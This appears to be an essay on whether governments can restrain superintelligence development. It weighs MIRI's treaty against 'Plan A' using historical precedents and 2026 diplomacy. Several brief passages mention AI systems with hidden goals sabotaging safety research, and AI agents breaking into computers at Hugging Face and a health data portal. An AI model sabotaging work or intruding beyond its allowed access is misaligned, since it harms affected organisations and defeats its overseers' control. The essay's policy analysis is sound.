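MIRI's treaty would leave people with roughly the AI they have today, plus any exceptions the technical body allowed. Plan A promises much more. Its economy roughly doubles every year in the 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, while everyone else lives well on a public dividend. Alexander argues that this "slow" future would bring cures for cancer sooner than most AI enthusiasts expect. He admits that his argument fails if AI would otherwise produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. The controls would then delay useful products and prevent little harm.

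MIRI's researchers want the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. Before it could end, scientists would need to spend years solving problems of keeping AI's goals in line with people's, and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are more specific than those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but nobody can fully test the methods on a superintelligence before building one. America and China would also both have to agree to end the halt, so either could keep it in place for fear of falling behind afterwards, even if the science was ready.

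Plan A proposes a faster route to safe superintelligence. In the mid-2030s, developers would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would run billions of copies in guarded data centres to work on making superintelligence safe. MIRI's researchers consider this a gamble, because the systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might have hidden goals and sabotage the work. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish within a decade without such help.

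The pause could continue if the work failed, but Alexander gives reasons the deal might not last. Relations between the two countries could break down, a hidden project would eventually catch up, and improving technology would let smaller and smaller laboratories build dangerous systems. He therefore wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

If all goes well, governments would hand their most dangerous powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to AI in about 2040. People would still decide everyday policy, but the AI could refuse an order to launch. Alexander sees this as protection against coups and reckless leaders. It would be a strange outcome for anyone who opposed building superintelligence because people might lose control, since the agreement would end with governments giving up some of that control by choice.

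## What past attempts at collective restraint achieved

No treaty on superintelligence exists, and many people think none could last, because whatever can be built will be built. That claim is almost impossible to refute, since anything not yet built might still be built later. It can be tested against history only if it includes a time limit, say a few decades, and specifies whether everyone able to build a valuable technology will do so or only somebody will.

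A counterexample to either version must be a technology that people knew how to build and some of them wanted, but that they decided to leave alone. A project that its backers dropped because it cost too much does not count. The weaker version matters more for superintelligence, since one builder might be enough to cause a disaster.

### How AI came to seem inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back more than a century. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be more certain that technology would transform humanity than how it would do so. Ten years later he gave three reasons: technological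 progress keeps accelerating, an intelligence explosion will follow, and people will do anything to get there before their competitors.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but thought that a faster-improving one always takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. Modis's own forecasts have not been accurate either. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent.

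Fisher and Severini call the belief that AI will certainly transform society "strong" and the belief that it probably will "weak". Holding the strong belief requires being sure that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history follows a stable pattern and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini think this requires something closer to faith than to science. They also argue that the belief reinforces itself, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

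Game theory supports the argument if the rivals are in a stag hunt, where a developer races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it expected the other not to. The argument therefore explains the behaviour of two governments that fear each other better than that of a company expecting enormous profits. But it shows that Vinge's third reason is a prediction about what people will choose, and there is a historical record of such choices.

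### The bomb

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up, and neither side gave way. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

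The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted international control of atomic energy, but they disagreed over which of them would be vulnerable while it was being set up. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, though, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

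Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons long ago but did not, which is strong evidence against the claim that everyone who can build a valuable technology will. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not deserve all the credit, because both countries also had American protection. The treaty has also had failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. An AI treaty that counted only declared chips would have the same weakness.

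### Germs and genes

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, when the country already had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

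Tens of thousands of people worked on these weapons, and a police state kept them quiet for well over a decade. This counts against MIRI's hope that governments could police a similar or smaller number of AI researchers. The United States had given up its own weapons without being able to check on its rival, but that was much easier because it did not expect to need them.

Biologists did better in the case AI researchers mention most often. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of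 its grants in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the work proved safer than many had feared. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work before anyone is hurt. But the pause lasted only about seven months, the researchers expected to resume, and most of them depended on public money, which gave their funders influence over them. Nobody has comparable influence over the AI companies. The scientists also left biological weapons off the agenda, so they never had to settle the question that most divides governments.

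### Ozone and edited babies

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments banned them, rich countries helped poorer ones to pay for substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Production of the controlled chemicals has since fallen by almost 99 per cent.

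The Montreal Protocol had an unusual advantage in that anyone can detect cheating by sampling the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace there. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Gene editing offers the closest parallel to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the procedure was safe enough and there was broad agreement in society that it was appropriate. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its criminal law. In 2020,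 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited the practice and none that explicitly permitted it.

The declaration failed to prevent the first case, but He's example did not start a rush. That is a respectable result for a technology that affects one family at a time, but it would be a very poor one for superintelligence, because the first violation might leave no chance to recover. The restraint has also been easy to maintain so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. It may weaken as investment arrives, and in 2025 American start-ups announced that they would research embryo editing.

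Human cloning is a better counterexample to the claim that somebody always goes ahead. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later, yet nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. However, hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning a person.

### What the cases have in common with AI

| Case | Harm people could see | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking | Substitute | Commercial value | Timing |
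|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Two destroyed cities | Two main rivals | Hard without inspectors | None | Little at the time | After use |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same | Dozens of states | Moderate | Protection by an ally | Low for bombs, high for reactors | After five states had the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Little | A few states | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | None | After limited use |
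| Asilomar | None | A few hundred laboratories | Fairly easy | Safer versions of the experiments | Low, but soon high | Before any harm |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole | A few dozen manufacturers | Easy | Other chemicals | Moderate | After decades of use |
| Gene-edited babies | Possible harm to three children | Many clinics | Hard | Embryo screening | Low so far | Mostly before use |
| Superintelligence | Incidents with weaker AI | A few companies and states | Easier for data centres than for algorithms | Existing and specialised AI, in part | Enormous | Before use |

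The value of what was given up and the availability of substitutes seem to matter most. In every case where restraint largely held, those who held back lost little or could get most of what they wanted in another way. Easy checking helps, but it was not always necessary, since hardly anybody inspects fertility clinics for edited embryos. Visible harm helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, but the Baruch Plan failed even though the harm from nuclear weapons was visible.

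Very few organisations can currently build the most capable AI systems, which clearly makes restraint easier. The main obstacle is that AI is far more valuable than spray cans or edited embryos. Specialised AI could provide some of that value, for instance by finding new drugs, but it would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals. The nearest precedent for that case is the Baruch Plan.

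None of the six cases supports the idea that people have no choice, but none shows people permanently giving up something that both armies and companies badly wanted. The cases offer much better evidence that societies can delay a technology, limit who may have it and set rules for its use than that they can maintain a lasting worldwide ban.

### Summits and statements on AI

Governments began meeting specifically about advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that America, China and India signed a declaration there, agreeing to work together on the risks. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi covered more and more subjects. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which favours voluntary measures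 led by industry and creates a shared collection of optional safety tools.

Mint's opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* notes that the first meeting was called an AI "Safety" summit, and that the organisers have since replaced "Safety" with "Action" and then "Impact". In November, Stanford University's AI100 project published its first general report in five years. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the report found that the talks had made no progress and that the declarations had no legal force.

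The G20 group of large economies has reached a more definite agreement, but it discourages restraint. Ministers meeting in North Carolina on 2 September endorsed an American text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), with the backing of all members, including China and Russia. The principles are not binding, as Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. They advise governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider what is lost when a useful product is delayed.

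The ministers' wording leaves room to regulate superintelligence. In the passage published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, new regulation should focus on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address", and superintelligence would fit that description. Some participants wanted more. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen called for close international coordination after the summer's attacks by AI models, and that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis raised the need for international standards and oversight.

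The G20's leaders still had to adopt the principles, so in early December there was no outcome to judge. Their summit was due to take place at Trump's Florida golf club on 14 and 15 December, according to enikos.gr's *G20*.

### Europe's law and Washington's accord

The European Union's AI Act is the only measure here with penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market.

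The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, doubts that the law will have much effect, because Europe has only one notable AI company, France's Mistral. This somewhat underrates the law, which also covers American and Chinese developers who want European customers. A more serious weakness is that it mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. It might never apply to a California developer that used a new system only to build the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

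The United States has taken a different course, which Ferguson stresses was a choice. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator. In June, Trump set up voluntary reviews in which the government asks companies to submit new models 30 days before release.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

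Voluntary schemes sometimes work. Ferguson's example is the new industry safety institute that every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He quotes the political scientist Andy Hall's four ingredients for such schemes: independent experts, a penalty for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts to back up the verdicts. The accord could provide the experts if its auditors are independent. Its participants include most of the leading American companies but no Chinese ones. It has no penalty for staying out and no outside body to back up the verdicts, whereas a nuclear utility that ignored the institute still had to face a federal regulator that could close its reactors.

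### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their meeting in Beijing in May produced a general framework for "strategic stability" between the two countries. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. They announced this in separate statements. The only document CBS News mentions them agreeing to sign was about crisis communication between their armed forces.

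Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and that he did not want to open up its technology. The Express Tribune's headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), gives Beijing's warmer description of the talks.

Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a warning channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. A government that relies on voluntary reports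 could easily miss such an incident and have no warning to pass on.

In November, before the third meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. On 19 November the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

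Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The reported agreement is therefore less formal than the one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

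| Occasion | What is in writing | What was only said | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed declaration on managing risks together | | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration with 88 endorsements | | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | | Fines, removal from the market |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Carolina Principles | | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed promises by six companies | That it is "morally binding" | None |
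| US and China, September 2026 | Separate statements on a warning channel and a dialogue | That America will not slow down | None |
| US and China, November 2026 | China's account of Xi's call for human control | That people must take part in military decisions | None |

China's position is less clear than Xi's words suggest. He asks for human control of AI, but his government wants American chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Earlier, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had accused America of using safety limits to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. A government that sees safety as a pretext may want to avoid accidents and still refuse any limit that preserves America's lead.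 The Soviet Union had much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

### Two readings of the record

Optimists can point out that successful agreements often started small. The Montreal Protocol initially required only half the reductions it eventually achieved. The nuclear powers set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks. Ferguson wants the two governments to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control, without going through a similar crisis first. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could lay a foundation for later cooperation. On this reading, the warning channel is equivalent to the hotline.

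The comparison also gives grounds for pessimism, because limits came slowly. America and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their largest missiles in 1972, nine years after they set up their hotline. At the same pace, a channel set up in 2026 would lead to limits on AI in 2035, which is later than many forecasters expect superintelligence. The number of warheads also grew greatly in those nine years. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have come close to the most that relations between America and China allow. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept second place.

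The pessimists describe what governments have done so far more accurately, since America and China have agreed to nothing that would slow either of them down. This does not prove that they could not agree to more, because neither has yet seriously proposed a limit that the other could accept or reject.

### Six cases are very few

Past cases can support either reading partly because there are so few of them. If each of the six features compared could only be present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of those. People who think substitutes matter most and people who think the number of actors does can both find the pattern they expect. The cases also affected one another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exists partly because the Baruch Plan failed, and the United States could give up germ weapons partly because it had nuclear ones.

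Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember the atomic bomb because somebody built it and the ozone treaty because it worked. They rarely write histories of technologies that a ministry or laboratory quietly decided not to pursue, so restraint may be more common than it looks. Unnoticed violations are missing from the record too, and including them would make restraint look less successful.

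Assessments of collective restraint have also changed with time. In 1950, after the Baruch Plan had failed and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, a historian might have concluded that restraint was hopeless. By 1990 the ozone treaty was growing stronger and the superpowers were scrapping missiles, so the same historian could have been much more hopeful, even though Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, was still running.
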